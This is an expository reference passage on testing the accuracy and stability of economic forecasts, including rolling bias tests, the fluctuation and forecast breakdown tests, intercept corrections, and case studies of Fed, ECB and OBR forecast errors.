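The standard test for bias regresses the forecast error on a constant and the forecast itself. Both coefficients should be zero if the errors average zero and the forecast does not help to predict them. Over the whole sample, the p-value was 0.81 for the Fed and 0.80 for the survey, because the errors of the two periods cancelled out. Rossi then ran the test in rolling windows, using a critical value that allows for picking the worst window. This test rejected unbiasedness for both forecasters, so the long runs of one-sided errors are unlikely to be due to chance.

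The ranking of the two forecasters also changed. Giacomini and Rossi (2014), in *Forecasting in Nonstationary Environments*, found that the Fed's inflation forecasts were more accurate than the survey's for most of the 1970s and 1980s. The survey's forecasts became as accurate as the Fed's in the 1990s and 2000s, and eventually more accurate.

The Fed's and the survey's forecasts of output growth three quarters ahead were roughly on target from 2003 to 2007, but then badly underestimated the depth of the 2007–2009 recession. The Fed was more accurate than the survey during the recession but less accurate just after the crisis, when it overestimated the recovery by more than the survey did.

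The accuracy of individual predictors also changes over time. Giacomini and Rossi cite evidence that the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates predicted US output growth well in the early 1980s but not afterwards. Credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, became more useful, especially in the financial crisis. Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo (2023) found in *Survey density forecast comparison in small samples* that the density forecasts in the European Central Bank's survey improved over time.

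### The survey's lead by decade

Coroneo and Iacone compared the US survey with a no-change forecast in three periods of forty quarters each. The table gives their fixed-b test statistics for output growth, computed with a bandwidth of 6. Positive values mean the survey had the lower MSFE. The critical values are 2.41 at the 5 per cent level and 1.98 at the 10 per cent level.

| Period | Current quarter | 1 quarter ahead | 2 ahead | 3 ahead | 4 ahead |
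|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1996 | 3.92 | 2.18 | 2.52 | 1.68 | 2.01 |
| 1997–2006 | 2.28 | 3.01 | 1.23 | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| 2007–2016 | 2.19 | 1.59 | 1.22 | 1.09 | 1.10 |

The survey's accuracy advantage seems to weaken over time. It is significant at the 10 per cent level at four horizons in the first decade, two in the second and one in the third. Only the current-quarter advantage is significant in all three decades.

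Much of this pattern could be sampling noise. Each statistic is the survey's lead divided by its standard error, so it has a sampling error of about 1. If the true lead were two standard errors in every decade, the statistic would exceed 2.41 only about a third of the time, and in two cases out of three the lead would be significant in some decades but not in others.

A rough test for change between decades compares the three statistics at each horizon with their average. For the current quarter, the average is 2.80 and the squared deviations from it sum to 1.9. If the true ratio of lead to standard error had been constant, a sum at least this large would occur 39 per cent of the time. At the other horizons, the corresponding probabilities are between 57 and 86 per cent. Sampling noise alone could therefore explain all the variation between decades.

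But this does not show that the lead was constant. With only three statistics to compare, the ratio in one decade would have to differ by almost four standard errors for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The lead in percentage points could also have changed in proportion to the volatility of growth, which would leave the ratio the same.

The other variables do not all show a decline. For current-quarter inflation, the statistic rose from 1.36 to 2.23 and then 2.75. For the three-month Treasury bill rate four quarters ahead, it fell from 2.63 to 1.16 and then −0.46. This is the largest variation among the twenty combinations of variable and horizon that Coroneo and Iacone tested. By the same rough test, it would occur by chance 9 per cent of the time, so one such result among twenty is unremarkable. It does have a plausible economic explanation, however, because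 US short-term interest rates stayed close to zero for most of the last decade, which made a no-change forecast very hard to beat.

### Plots of cumulative loss differences

Splitting the record into decades can hide a change that happened in the middle of one. A cumulative plot avoids this by adding up the loss differentials from the start of the evaluation sample:

Cₜ = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₜ

If d is the benchmark's squared error minus the model's, the line rises when the model is more accurate and falls when the benchmark is. A steady lead gives a roughly straight line, a reversal gives a peak or a trough, and a lead that comes from one extreme quarter gives a single jump.

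Suppose the average of d is 0.5 for twenty quarters and −0.5 for the next twenty, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1. On average, the line climbs to 10 and then returns to zero. The Diebold-Mariano test would usually fail to detect this reversal.

Noise also accumulates in the plot. If the two forecasts were equally accurate throughout, the line would be a random walk, and its highest and lowest points would be about 9 apart on average. Random walks often appear to have trends and turning points, so a peak suggests when accuracy may have changed but is weak evidence that it did.

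### The fluctuation test

The fluctuation test, which Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi published in 2010, allows for this noise. It calculates a statistic for every window of m consecutive quarters:

Fₜ = (sum of d over the window) / (σ̂√m)

Here σ̂² is the estimated long-run variance of d over the whole evaluation sample. The test rejects equal accuracy if the largest absolute value of F exceeds a critical value that allows for the number of windows. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the critical value is about 2.8 when the window is half the evaluation sample and 3.0 when it is 30 per cent.

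Rossi applies the fluctuation test to monthly forecasts of the pound-dollar exchange rate. One model predicts the change from the difference between British and US interest rates, and the benchmark is a random walk. Their MSFEs over the whole period were almost the same, at 0.0249 and 0.0245, and the difference was not significant in standard tests. The fluctuation test showed that the interest rate model was better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards.

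In short samples the test can miss even a large reversal. In the forty-quarter example with a window of twenty, the sum of d over the first half averages 10. If σ̂² is the ordinary variance of d, which is 1.25, F is about 2.0. If σ̂² includes covariances with the standard bandwidth of 4, it rises to about 1.9 because the reversal looks like persistent noise, and F falls to 1.6. With this second estimate, a reversal ten times as large would raise F only to 2.3, still below the critical value. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) reports a related finding by Martins and Perron that the test's power does not always increase with the size of the change.

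The economist also has to choose the window length. A long window dilutes a short episode, but a short window contains few observations. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) addresses episodes too brief for the usual methods. The test also covers only one horizon at a time, so *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) had to run it separately at 24 horizons and average the rejection rates. The method proposed in that paper searches over periods and horizons together.

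The test is also slow to detect a recent change. Each value of F describes accuracy at the middle of its window, so with a twenty-quarter window, the latest value describes accuracy about ten quarters ago.

Giacomini and Rossi proposed a one-time reversal test for a single lasting switch. It splits the sample at each possible date, tests whether the average of d is zero both before and after that date, and takes the largest statistic. The date with the largest statistic is the estimate of when the switch happened.

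### The forecast breakdown test

The cumulative plot and the fluctuation test compare two forecasts, so they would miss a deterioration that affected both equally. The forecast breakdown test of Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, instead compares a model with its own past fit. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (2018) sets out its main ingredient, the surprise loss. With squared errors, this is

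SLₜ = eₜ² − average squared residual in the estimation sample

The test statistic is the average surprise loss divided by its standard error:

t = √P × (average of SL) / σ̂

Here σ̂² is the estimated long-run variance of the surprise losses. A large positive value of the test statistic means the model forecasts worse than its fit suggested. The published version of the paper, *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns* (2009), found such a breakdown in Phillips curve forecasts of US inflation. It linked the breakdown to the volatility of inflation and to changes in how the Fed set interest rates.

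Some surprise loss is normal because least squares fits the estimation sample too closely. In a three-variable VAR with four lags, estimated on 100 usable quarters, each equation has 13 coefficients. If the shocks have a variance of 1, the average squared residual will be about 0.87 and the MSFE one quarter ahead about 1.15. The MSFE is about a third higher than the average squared residual, even though the economy has not changed. For models with many coefficients, economists have to allow for this difference before calling a positive surprise loss a breakdown.

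The test can also miss real deterioration. Suppose the in-sample fit implies an MSFE of 1, and the actual MSFE is 1 for the first thirty quarters of the evaluation sample and 2 for the last ten. The average surprise loss is 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.30, so the statistic is only about 0.8. *Testing for changes in forecasting performance* shows that when the economist estimates the model once and keeps the coefficients fixed, the test is equivalent to a test for a single change in average loss at the start of the evaluation sample. A change at any other date is therefore harder to detect.

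A fall in the variance of the shocks can completely hide a forecast breakdown. If that variance falls from 1 to 0.6 while a new bias adds 0.4 to the mean squared forecast error (MSFE), the MSFE is still 1. The test also requires residuals from an estimation sample, so it cannot be used on survey forecasts.

Chiu, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *A New Approach for Detecting Shifts in Forecast Accuracy*, argue that the usual tests put too much weight on avoiding false alarms and so have low power in small samples. Their procedure sets the false alarm rate by taking into account how much a missed breakdown would harm a central bank. A bank that can easily re-examine a model, but would be badly harmed by relying on a broken one, should accept a false alarm rate above 5 per cent.

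### Parameter breaks and changes in accuracy

Rossi argues that testing whether the model's coefficients have changed cannot replace testing whether its accuracy has, because a break in the coefficients is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in accuracy.

Both points follow from a model with one predictor. Let next quarter's outcome be

y = βx + ε

where x is known at the forecast origin and has a mean of zero, and ε is an independent surprise with a variance of 1. A forecaster who ignores x always predicts zero. This forecaster's expected squared error is 1 plus β² times the variance of x. The numbers in the table are invented.

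| | β | Variance of x | MSFE of the zero forecast | MSFE if β is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| β doubles and x becomes steadier | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| β stays the same and x becomes more volatile | 0.5 | 4 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

A parameter break is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in forecast accuracy. The zero forecast's MSFE increases by 60 per cent when x becomes more volatile and β stays the same, but its accuracy does not change when β doubles and x becomes less volatile.

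The same applies to comparisons between forecasters. When x becomes more volatile, the lead of a forecaster who knows β grows from 0.25 to 1.00, even though neither forecaster has changed methods. The survey's lead for the Treasury bill rate could have shrunk because there was less movement in interest rates left to predict.

Rossi concludes that economists interested in forecast performance should test the losses directly. The advice is sound, but the case where β doubles requires two changes to offset each other exactly, which would be a coincidence in practice. Many parameter breaks do harm forecasts, above all location shifts, which change a variable's average level or growth rate. Knowing whether the coefficients have changed also helps in deciding how to respond to a loss of accuracy. If only the volatility of x has risen, re-estimating the model on a shorter window would make the estimates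 noisier without correcting anything.

### Projections that assume a policy target

A published number may also miss the outturn because it is a projection, which describes what would follow from a stated assumption, such as that the central bank does what is needed to meet its target. An unconditional forecast instead allows for whatever policy the forecaster expects, including policy mistakes.

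The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, publishes its participants' projections every quarter. According to the committee's description, quoted in Metals Mine's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections* (2026), they cover the "most likely outcomes" for growth, unemployment and inflation. Each participant bases them on their own "assessment of appropriate monetary policy". FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, September 2025* (2025) stresses that they are neither a committee plan nor a decision about future policy. They are also separate from the Greenbook forecasts, which the staff produce.

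Steil and Schuster (August 2026) criticised the Fed's inflation projections in *Why the Fed's Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless—Or Worse*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. They wrote that the median projections two and three years ahead are "invariably almost exactly 2 percent", the Fed's target. They thought the projections reflect where policymakers want inflation to go and have almost no predictive content beyond one year.

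The table shows median projections of PCE inflation over the four quarters of each year. The June 2026 figures, the latest when Steil and Schuster wrote, are from FRED's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Personal Consumption Expenditures Inflation Rate* (2026). The March 2025 figures are from YCharts' *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025), and the others are from a Chapman University table.

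| Year projected | Published March 2025 | Published December 2025 | Published March 2026 | Published June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 2027 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 2028 | not yet included | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The figures support the claim about projections two and three years ahead. In December 2025, two and three years before the ends of 2027 and 2028, the median inflation projections for those years were 2.1 and 2.0 per cent. Over the next six months, the median for 2026 rose by 1.2 percentage points while the median for 2028 did not change. Individual participants' projections also did not go below the target. In September 2025, according to FRED, the lowest projection for both 2027 and 2028 was exactly 2.0 per cent. Inflation was above target at the time, but a group making unconditional forecasts three years ahead would probably include someone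 who expected it to fall below 2 per cent.

The broader claim about everything beyond one year is less secure. In June 2026, eighteen months before the end of 2027, the median projection for 2027 inflation had risen to 2.3 per cent. The median for core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, was 2.5 per cent. These projections responded only slightly to news, and their accuracy cannot be scored until the 2027 data are published. Participants also disagreed about 2028. The midpoint of the full range in FRED was 2.15 per cent, so at least one participant projected 2.2 per cent or more. All four sets of projections date from a period of above-target inflation, so they do not show what the committee projects when inflation is too low.

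Policymakers would probably reply that the inflation projection is supposed to return to 2 per cent, because two or three years is usually long enough for interest rates to affect prices. A participant who projected 3 per cent inflation in 2028 under appropriate policy would be admitting either that the policy was not appropriate or that the target was out of reach. On this view, the projections are useful because they show how quickly participants expect inflation to return to the target and what interest rates and unemployment they think this will require.

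The reply is reasonable. Convergence is not by itself a sign of wishful thinking, because an ordinary statistical forecast can follow almost the same path as a projection that assumes success. The two-variable VAR at the start of this reference has no target, only an estimated mean of 2 per cent. In its forecast from quarter 60, the average gap between inflation and 2 per cent falls to 28 per cent of the first year's gap in the second year and 7 per cent in the third. The committee's June 2026 medians imply 19 per cent and zero for the same years of the forecast.

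But accepting this reply also means accepting that the distant inflation figures are not independent evidence about future inflation. They should not count for or against the committee's forecasting record. A projection that is always 2.0 has the same MSFE as a constant forecast of 2.0. That MSFE may be low if inflation stays near the target, but the projection gives no information about which years will have high or low inflation. When the projection is wrong, the cause may be an unforeseen shock, a misjudgement of how the economy works, or a policy that differed from what participants had assumed. The cause is harder to identify from the median, because each participant assumes a different policy. The phrase "most likely outcomes" adds to the confusion, because the public may read the numbers as unconditional forecasts.

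The group behind the median can also change. According to FRED Blog, the June 2026 projections came from 18 of the committee's 19 members because the new Fed chair, Kevin Warsh, did not submit any. Saphir (2026) reported in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review* that Warsh had also started a review of the Fed's communications. If the review changes what participants submit or what they assume about policy, the accuracy of earlier projections will be an even weaker guide to the accuracy of later ones.

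## How to judge a projection that departs from recent data

The Fed's projections and a stationary VAR's forecasts can both show inflation falling while it is still rising. Whether to believe them depends on why inflation has been rising, which is seldom clear at the time.

### Four explanations of the gap

Suppose inflation has risen for several quarters and a model forecasts a fall. The rise may be noise, within the range of past forecast errors. It may partly disappear when the statistical agency revises the data. It may be real but temporary, like the effect of a higher sales tax on annual inflation, in which case the forecast of a fall is right. Or there may have been a location shift, so that inflation now moves around a higher level than the one the forecasts return to.

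The one-quarter forecast errors can help distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a single equation has a coefficient of 0.7 on last quarter's inflation and there are no other surprises.

| What happened | Error in quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A temporary shock raised inflation by 1 point | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agency published one figure 1 point too high | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
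| The mean rose by 1 point | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

After the temporary shock, the next forecast starts from the higher figure and correctly predicts how much of the shock will fade. If the figure was erroneous, the next forecast is 0.7 points too high, so the error changes sign. After a location shift, every forecast is 0.3 points too low until new data move the estimated mean. Ordinary noise adds errors of both signs to all three rows and often hides the pattern.

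A location shift is more visible at longer horizons. In this example, the error grows to 0.76 points four quarters ahead and 0.94 points eight quarters ahead, but those forecasts overlap and take longer to score. Other evidence can arrive sooner. The size of past revisions indicates how much of the movement might be revised away, and a tax change drops out of annual inflation on a known date. A shift in average inflation would probably also appear in wage settlements.

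Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, distinguish seven sources of forecast error and conclude that unanticipated location shifts are the main cause of systematic failure. Several other sources, such as a wrong lag length, can make errors larger without pushing them in one direction. A run of errors with the same sign is therefore a reason to suspect that the model's mean is wrong. It does not prove that the mean shifted recently, because a model that missed an earlier shift would produce the same run.

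### The recent trend as a rival forecast

An economist can test the objection that inflation is plainly rising by writing it as a forecasting rule. The simplest rule is no change. A trend rule might add the rise over the past four quarters to the latest value to forecast inflation four quarters ahead. Scoring the rule at every origin where the model made a forecast, including those where a trend was about to end, keeps the comparison from being limited to the episodes people happen to remember.

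Trend rules do badly when a series has a stable mean, because they extend movements that are already fading. If the series has a coefficient of 0.7 and surprises with variance 1, the MSFE four quarters ahead is 1.85 for a model that uses the true coefficients, 2.98 for the no-change forecast, and 8.22 for the trend rule.

The ranking can reverse after a location shift. Suppose the mean moved by δ some time ago and the series has settled around its new level, but the model still uses the old mean. The no-change forecast then beats the model at every horizon if δ is larger than the standard deviation of the series, which is 1.4 points here. The trend rule beats the model four quarters ahead only if δ is larger than 3.3 points. Evidence of a shift therefore supports staying near the latest level more than it supports extending the latest slope.

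The further apart two forecasts are, the fewer outturns are needed to tell which is better. In the two-variable example, the VAR forecast inflation of 5 per cent for the next quarter and a straight-line trend gave 7. If surprises have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the outturn would be closer to the better-centred forecast 98 per cent of the time. If the forecasts differed by only 0.3 points, this would happen 62 per cent of the time, and the Diebold-Mariano statistic would take about 43 quarters to reach 1.96 on average. It therefore helps to score separately the forecast origins where the model and the trend differed by more than a threshold chosen in advance.

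### Why trend estimates are worst at the end of the sample

The recent trend is an estimate, and it is hardest to estimate in the latest quarter. When we fit a straight line to 21 quarters of data with independent deviations of variance 1, the variance of the line's estimated height is 0.05 in the middle quarter, 0.18 in the last quarter and 0.30 four quarters beyond the data. The estimate is less precise in the last quarter than in the middle because the last quarter has observations on only one side.

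Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, tested real-time estimates of the US output gap, the difference between output and its trend. They applied eight methods, from a straight-line trend to models that also use inflation, to the data available in each quarter from 1966 to 1997. They compared the results with estimates from data published in 2000.

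The revisions were about as large as the output gaps themselves. For five of the eight methods, the original estimate had the wrong sign more than 40 per cent of the time. The correlation between original and final estimates ranged from 0.49 to 0.89. The errors also lasted, with a correlation of at least 0.80 between one quarter's revision and the next. Around business cycle peaks, all the methods underestimated output relative to trend, seven of them by more than 1.5 per cent on average.

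To separate the effect of data revisions from that of later quarters, Orphanides and van Norden repeated the exercise with the final data, cutting them off at each quarter in turn. Data revisions typically changed the estimated gap by less than 2 per cent of output. Most of the total revision came from the arrival of later quarters, so better data would not have solved the problem. At the trough of the 1975 recession, the straight-line method originally showed output far below trend, but the final estimate of the gap was close to zero. *The Reliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time* (Orphanides and van Norden, 1999), the earlier version of the study, reports revisions of 8 to 10 percentage points in that period.

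Adding inflation to the models did not make the output gap estimates more reliable, because it also added coefficients to estimate. Expert judgement did not remove the problem either. Revisions to the Federal Reserve staff's estimates for the 1980s and early 1990s had a root mean square of 2.84 per cent, larger than the gap's standard deviation of 2.44 per cent. These results should make an economist equally cautious about a projection that depends on closing an output gap and a critic's claim to have just identified a new trend.

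### Testing a run of misses

Suppose inflation has exceeded the forecast by 0.3 points on average over four quarters, and past forecast errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of their average is 0.5/√4, or 0.25, so the average miss is 1.2 standard errors from zero. That is well below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level.

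Errors are often correlated, particularly when all four outturns are set against one projection made a year ago, since an early surprise affects every later quarter. If the correlation is 0.5 between adjacent errors, 0.25 two quarters apart and 0.125 three quarters apart, the variance of the average is

(0.5²/16) × [4 + 2 × (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 + 0.125)] = 0.129

The standard error rises to 0.36, and the same average miss is only about 0.8 standard errors from zero. (This keeps the standard deviation at 0.5 for all four errors. In a real projection it usually grows with the horizon, and the calculation should allow for that.)

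If the test does not reject the model, that is only weak evidence that the model is sound. In the example with a coefficient of 0.7, a 1-point rise in the mean biased one-quarter forecasts by 0.3 points, so a projection with that bias could be wrong by almost a full point two years ahead. With four errors, the test would detect such a bias 22 per cent of the time if the errors were independent and 13 per cent of the time if they were correlated. An average miss of 0.3 points would have to continue for 11 quarters to become significant if the errors were independent, and for about 31 if they were correlated.

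The standard deviation should come from earlier out-of-sample errors, not from residuals. The threshold of 1.96 is too lenient if the economist chose the last four quarters because they looked odd.

### Testing several variables together

A multivariate projection can miss on several variables at once, and counting the misses separately is misleading when the errors are correlated. The usual joint measure is the squared distance e′Σ⁻¹e, which is also part of the joint log score. For two errors a and b, measured in standard deviations and with correlation ρ, this is

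D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

If the errors are normal and the forecasts unbiased, D² exceeds 5.99 only 5 per cent of the time.

Forecasts of inflation on two price indexes might have errors with a correlation of 0.8. If each forecast misses by 1.5 standard deviations, neither miss is unusual on its own.

| | Calculation | D² | Probability of a larger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both outturns too high | (2.25 − 3.6 + 2.25)/0.36 | 2.5 | 29% |
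| One too high, one too low | (2.25 + 3.6 + 2.25)/0.36 | 22.5 | 0.001% |

When both indexes rise faster than forecast, the second error largely repeats the first. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, their difference normally has a standard deviation only 0.63 times that of a single error. If the errors are in opposite directions and differ by 3 standard deviations of a single error, that difference is 4.7 times its usual size. In that case, either the relationship between the indexes has changed or one of the figures is wrong, as the published rent index was after the 2025 shutdown.

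The joint test can also find no significant departure when separate tests would. Two misses of 2 standard deviations in the same direction would each be significant alone, but their squared distance is 4.4, below the threshold.

These results depend heavily on the correlation. If it were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the squared distance for the misses in opposite directions would halve to 11.25. An economist who estimates the covariance matrix from forty past pairs of independent errors should raise the threshold from 5.99 to about 6.6. For eight errors tested together, the threshold would rise from 15.5 to about 22, so ten years of quarterly data are barely enough even for a joint test of four variables over two quarters.

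### Wrong assumptions or a wrong model

A sound model can produce an inaccurate projection if the paths assumed for energy prices, exchange rates or interest rates turn out to be wrong. To evaluate the model separately from those assumptions, Clark and McCracken (2014), in *Evaluating Conditional Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*, replace the assumed paths with the values the variables actually took.

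For one quarter ahead, a VAR's conditional forecast equals its unconditional forecast plus β times the surprise in the conditioning variable, where β is the covariance of the two surprises divided by the variance of that variable's surprise. Suppose a bank projected inflation of 3 per cent on the assumption that energy prices would rise by 5 per cent, as its model also predicted. Energy prices rose by 30 per cent, and inflation was 6. If β is 0.06, the corrected forecast is

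3 + 0.06 × (30 − 5) = 4.5

Half of the 3-point miss in inflation came from the energy assumption, and the other half came from the model or from ordinary surprises. The second half should be compared with the typical inflation error when energy prices are known. If errors in forecasting energy prices and inflation have a correlation of 0.8, knowing energy prices should reduce the standard deviation of inflation errors by 40 per cent. An original standard deviation of 1 point would fall to 0.6 points, so the remaining miss of 1.5 points is 2.5 standard deviations.

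The re-run uses information from after the forecast date, so it tests the model rather than the published projection. Its results are hardest to interpret when the conditioning variable responds to the variable being forecast. If a central bank raised interest rates because demand was strong, the standard VAR method can treat the higher rates as a sign of strong demand. An alternative method attributes the whole interest rate path to policy shocks, but its results depend on how the economist identifies those shocks.

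Correct assumptions can even make a forecast worse. McCracken and McGillicuddy (2017), in *An Empirical Investigation of Direct and Iterated Multistep Conditional Forecasts*, give an example in which both surprises have a variance of 1 and their correlation changes from ρ₀ to ρ₁ without the forecaster knowing. The MSFE of the conditional forecast is

1 + ρ₀² − 2ρ₀ρ₁

If the correlation stays at 0.8, the MSFE is 0.36. If it falls to 0.4, the MSFE is 1, the same as without knowing the conditioning variable, and if it falls to zero, the MSFE is 1.64. McCracken and McGillicuddy also compared VARs with direct regressions on thousands of small systems of US monthly series, conditioning on realised values. Direct regressions were clearly better for prices, wages and money in data from the calm period that began in the mid-1980s. A failed re-run therefore does not show which part of the model is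 at fault.

### When an intercept correction pays

A forecaster who suspects a location shift can try an intercept correction, which adds recent forecast errors to the new forecast. *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* (Clements and Hendry, 1996) derives the resulting trade-off between bias and variance.

Let the next error be δ + u, where δ is the bias caused by the shift and u is an independent surprise with variance σ². Without a correction, the expected squared error is σ² + δ². The average of the last m residuals is δ plus the average of m old surprises, if all of them came after the shift. Adding it to the forecast removes δ but brings in that average, which has a variance of σ²/m. The expected squared error becomes σ² + σ²/m, so the correction pays when

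δ² > σ²/m

With σ = 0.5, the bias must exceed 0.5 points to justify adding the last residual and 0.25 points to justify adding the average of the last four. The table gives the expected squared error for three sizes of bias.

| Correction | No bias | Bias of 0.3 | Bias of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.25 |
| Last residual | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average of last four | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
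| Average of last eight, with only four after the shift | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

For a bias of 0.3, correcting a forecast by the average of the last four residuals barely reduces the mean squared forecast error (MSFE), and if there has been no shift, it raises the MSFE by a quarter. A longer average adds less error but includes residuals from before a recent shift. In a single iterated equation, applying the correction at every step multiplies both sides of the condition for reducing the MSFE by the same factor, so the same rule applies at longer horizons, although the gains and losses are larger.

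Clements and Hendry tried these corrections on a model of UK wages, prices and unemployment estimated on data up to 1979. The model pulled wages and prices towards a long-run relationship that fitted the earlier data well but changed in the 1980s. They compared it with a VAR in changes, which contained no such relationship. The table gives RMSEs for the level of hourly earnings, in per cent, calculated from the biases and standard deviations they report.

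| Quarters ahead | No correction | Last residual added | Average of last four added | VAR in changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| 12 | 9.6 | 12.6 | 9.0 | 7.5 |

Twelve quarters ahead, adding the last residual cut the average error from 8.9 to 3.2 per cent but raised the standard deviation from 3.7 to 12.2. Adding the average of four residuals was better at every horizon. The VAR in changes did best at longer horizons, even though the long-run relationship was statistically significant in the estimation sample.

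These results come from a period with a large shift. Correcting a forecast by the last residual does harm when something other than a shift caused that residual. If a temporary shock added 1 point to inflation, the correction makes the next forecast 1 point too high. If the agency published a figure 1 point too high, the next forecast would already be 0.7 points too high, and the correction makes it 1.7 points too high. *Robust approaches to forecasting*, by Castle and Clements, compares newer devices under the same three problems of measurement error, one-off shocks and location shifts. Misdiagnosing the last error may be one reason intercept correction performed poorly in Clark and McCracken's comparison of 86 methods for US data.

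### The deflation that did not arrive after 2009

After the financial crisis, a common form of the Phillips curve implied that US prices would fall. In this form, people expect last year's inflation to continue, so every year of high unemployment lowers inflation further. The third column of the table illustrates this, assuming that inflation starts at 2 per cent, the sustainable unemployment rate is 5 per cent, and each point of unemployment above that rate takes 0.25 points off inflation. The fourth column uses the same numbers but holds expected inflation at 2 per cent. The last column gives actual core consumer price inflation, from December to December.

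| Year | Unemployment rate | Expectations follow last year's inflation | Expectations stay at 2% | Actual core inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 9.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 2010 | 9.6 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2011 | 8.9 | −1.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 2012 | 8.1 | −2.0 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Core inflation dipped and then returned to about 2 per cent, so its level before the crisis was a better guide than the projected decline. Mismeasured slack could explain part of the error. If the sustainable unemployment rate had been 6.5 per cent, the third column would end at −0.5 instead of −2.0. That is still deflation, so the treatment of expectations mattered more in this example.

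Many forecasters responded by tying expected inflation to the central bank's target and by assuming a weaker effect of unemployment. Rossi recalls that Stock and Watson had already argued in 1999 that the coefficients of the Phillips curve change over time. Orphanides and van Norden had also found, in work on real-time inflation forecasts, that models often performed differently in periods of high and low inflation, and had questioned the practical value of the output gap for forecasting inflation.

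### The inflation surge of 2021 to 2023

Assumptions of stable expectations and weak responses suited the 2010s but poorly described the years that followed. In December 2021, European Central Bank (ECB) staff projected euro area inflation of 3.2 per cent for 2022 and 1.8 per cent for both 2023 and 2024. Actual inflation was 8.4, 5.4 and 2.4 per cent. Inflation did return towards 2 per cent as projected, but about two years late and from a much higher peak.

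Ciccarelli and Kornprobst (2026), in *Still fit for purpose*, report that the ECB's models underestimated the inflation surge even when re-run with the actual paths of commodity prices, interest rates and exchange rates. Wrong assumptions about energy prices therefore do not fully explain the error. The paper gives two main reasons: firms and wage earners responded to higher costs faster than in the low-inflation years that dominated the estimation data, and larger energy price shocks had disproportionately larger effects. In a linear model, a 10 per cent rise in energy and food prices raises core prices by 0.09 per cent. The ECB's newer non-linear estimates range from 0.12 to 0.22 per cent, depending on the state of the economy.

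In December 2022, ECB staff projected inflation of 6.3 per cent for 2023, which turned out 0.9 points too high. A mechanical intercept correction would have added the previous year's miss of 5.2 points, raising the projection to 11.5 per cent and making it far less accurate. The main problem was the model's response to large shocks rather than its mean, since inflation did come back down.

The ECB has since re-estimated its core models on longer samples and added models in which firms change prices more often when inflation is high. Its short-term energy forecasts now treat fuel, gas and electricity separately, using Bayesian VARs that allow for outliers and changing volatility. For its March 2026 scenarios on the Middle East conflict, staff made prices respond more strongly to more severe shocks. Ciccarelli and Kornprobst do not report how accurately the new models forecast out of sample,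 so it is too early to say whether they will forecast better than the old ones.

In the meantime, policymakers relied on judgement. Kristin Forbes, a former Bank of England policymaker, said in August 2023, "We used to complain about errors in the models, but they're larger today". She wanted policymakers to watch incoming data and be ready to respond in either direction (Axios, *In Jackson Hole, central bankers see old economic models failing*, 2023). This is sensible when a model's responses no longer hold, but noise and later revisions affect incoming data most.

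### UK productivity forecasts that kept expecting recovery

Since 2010, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which makes the UK government's official economic forecasts, has repeatedly predicted a recovery in productivity growth that did not happen. NIESR's *The Missing Link* attributes the errors largely to assuming that growth would return to its average, with too little analysis of why it had slowed.

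Mean productivity growth depended on the period chosen. According to the Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* (2025), it was 2.2 per cent a year in the decade before the financial crisis and 0.5 per cent in the decade after it. The OBR justified its medium-term assumption as roughly halfway between the two, which would be 1.35 per cent. If growth stayed at 0.5 per cent, that assumption would be 0.85 points a year too high, half the error of assuming a full return to the old rate. Even this smaller error would put the level of productivity 4 per cent too high after five years and 9 per cent after ten.

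Part of the delay in changing course was reasonable. If annual growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 1 point, an economist needs about eleven years of independent data for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.85 points. However, forecasters can adjust before a change is statistically significant, and forecasts from a rival method did adjust that early. *Smooth robust multi-horizon forecasts* (Martinez, Castle and Hendry, 2022) proposed forecasts that adapt quickly after a break and are smoothed to limit the added noise. For UK productivity, the paper's smoothed random walk estimates average growth from the previous two years.

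The University of Oxford's *Why does the OBR keep making large forecasting errors* (2026) reports that, before the pandemic, a method based on a two-year average forecast productivity substantially more accurately than the OBR at horizons beyond about five quarters. The comparison used real-time data vintages and followed the OBR's changes in how it measured productivity. Extending the results through 2025 widened the difference at long horizons. This is good evidence that the OBR missed a location shift, although the long-horizon forecasts overlap heavily and all come from one prolonged slowdown. A two-year average would also be slow to pick up a genuine recovery.

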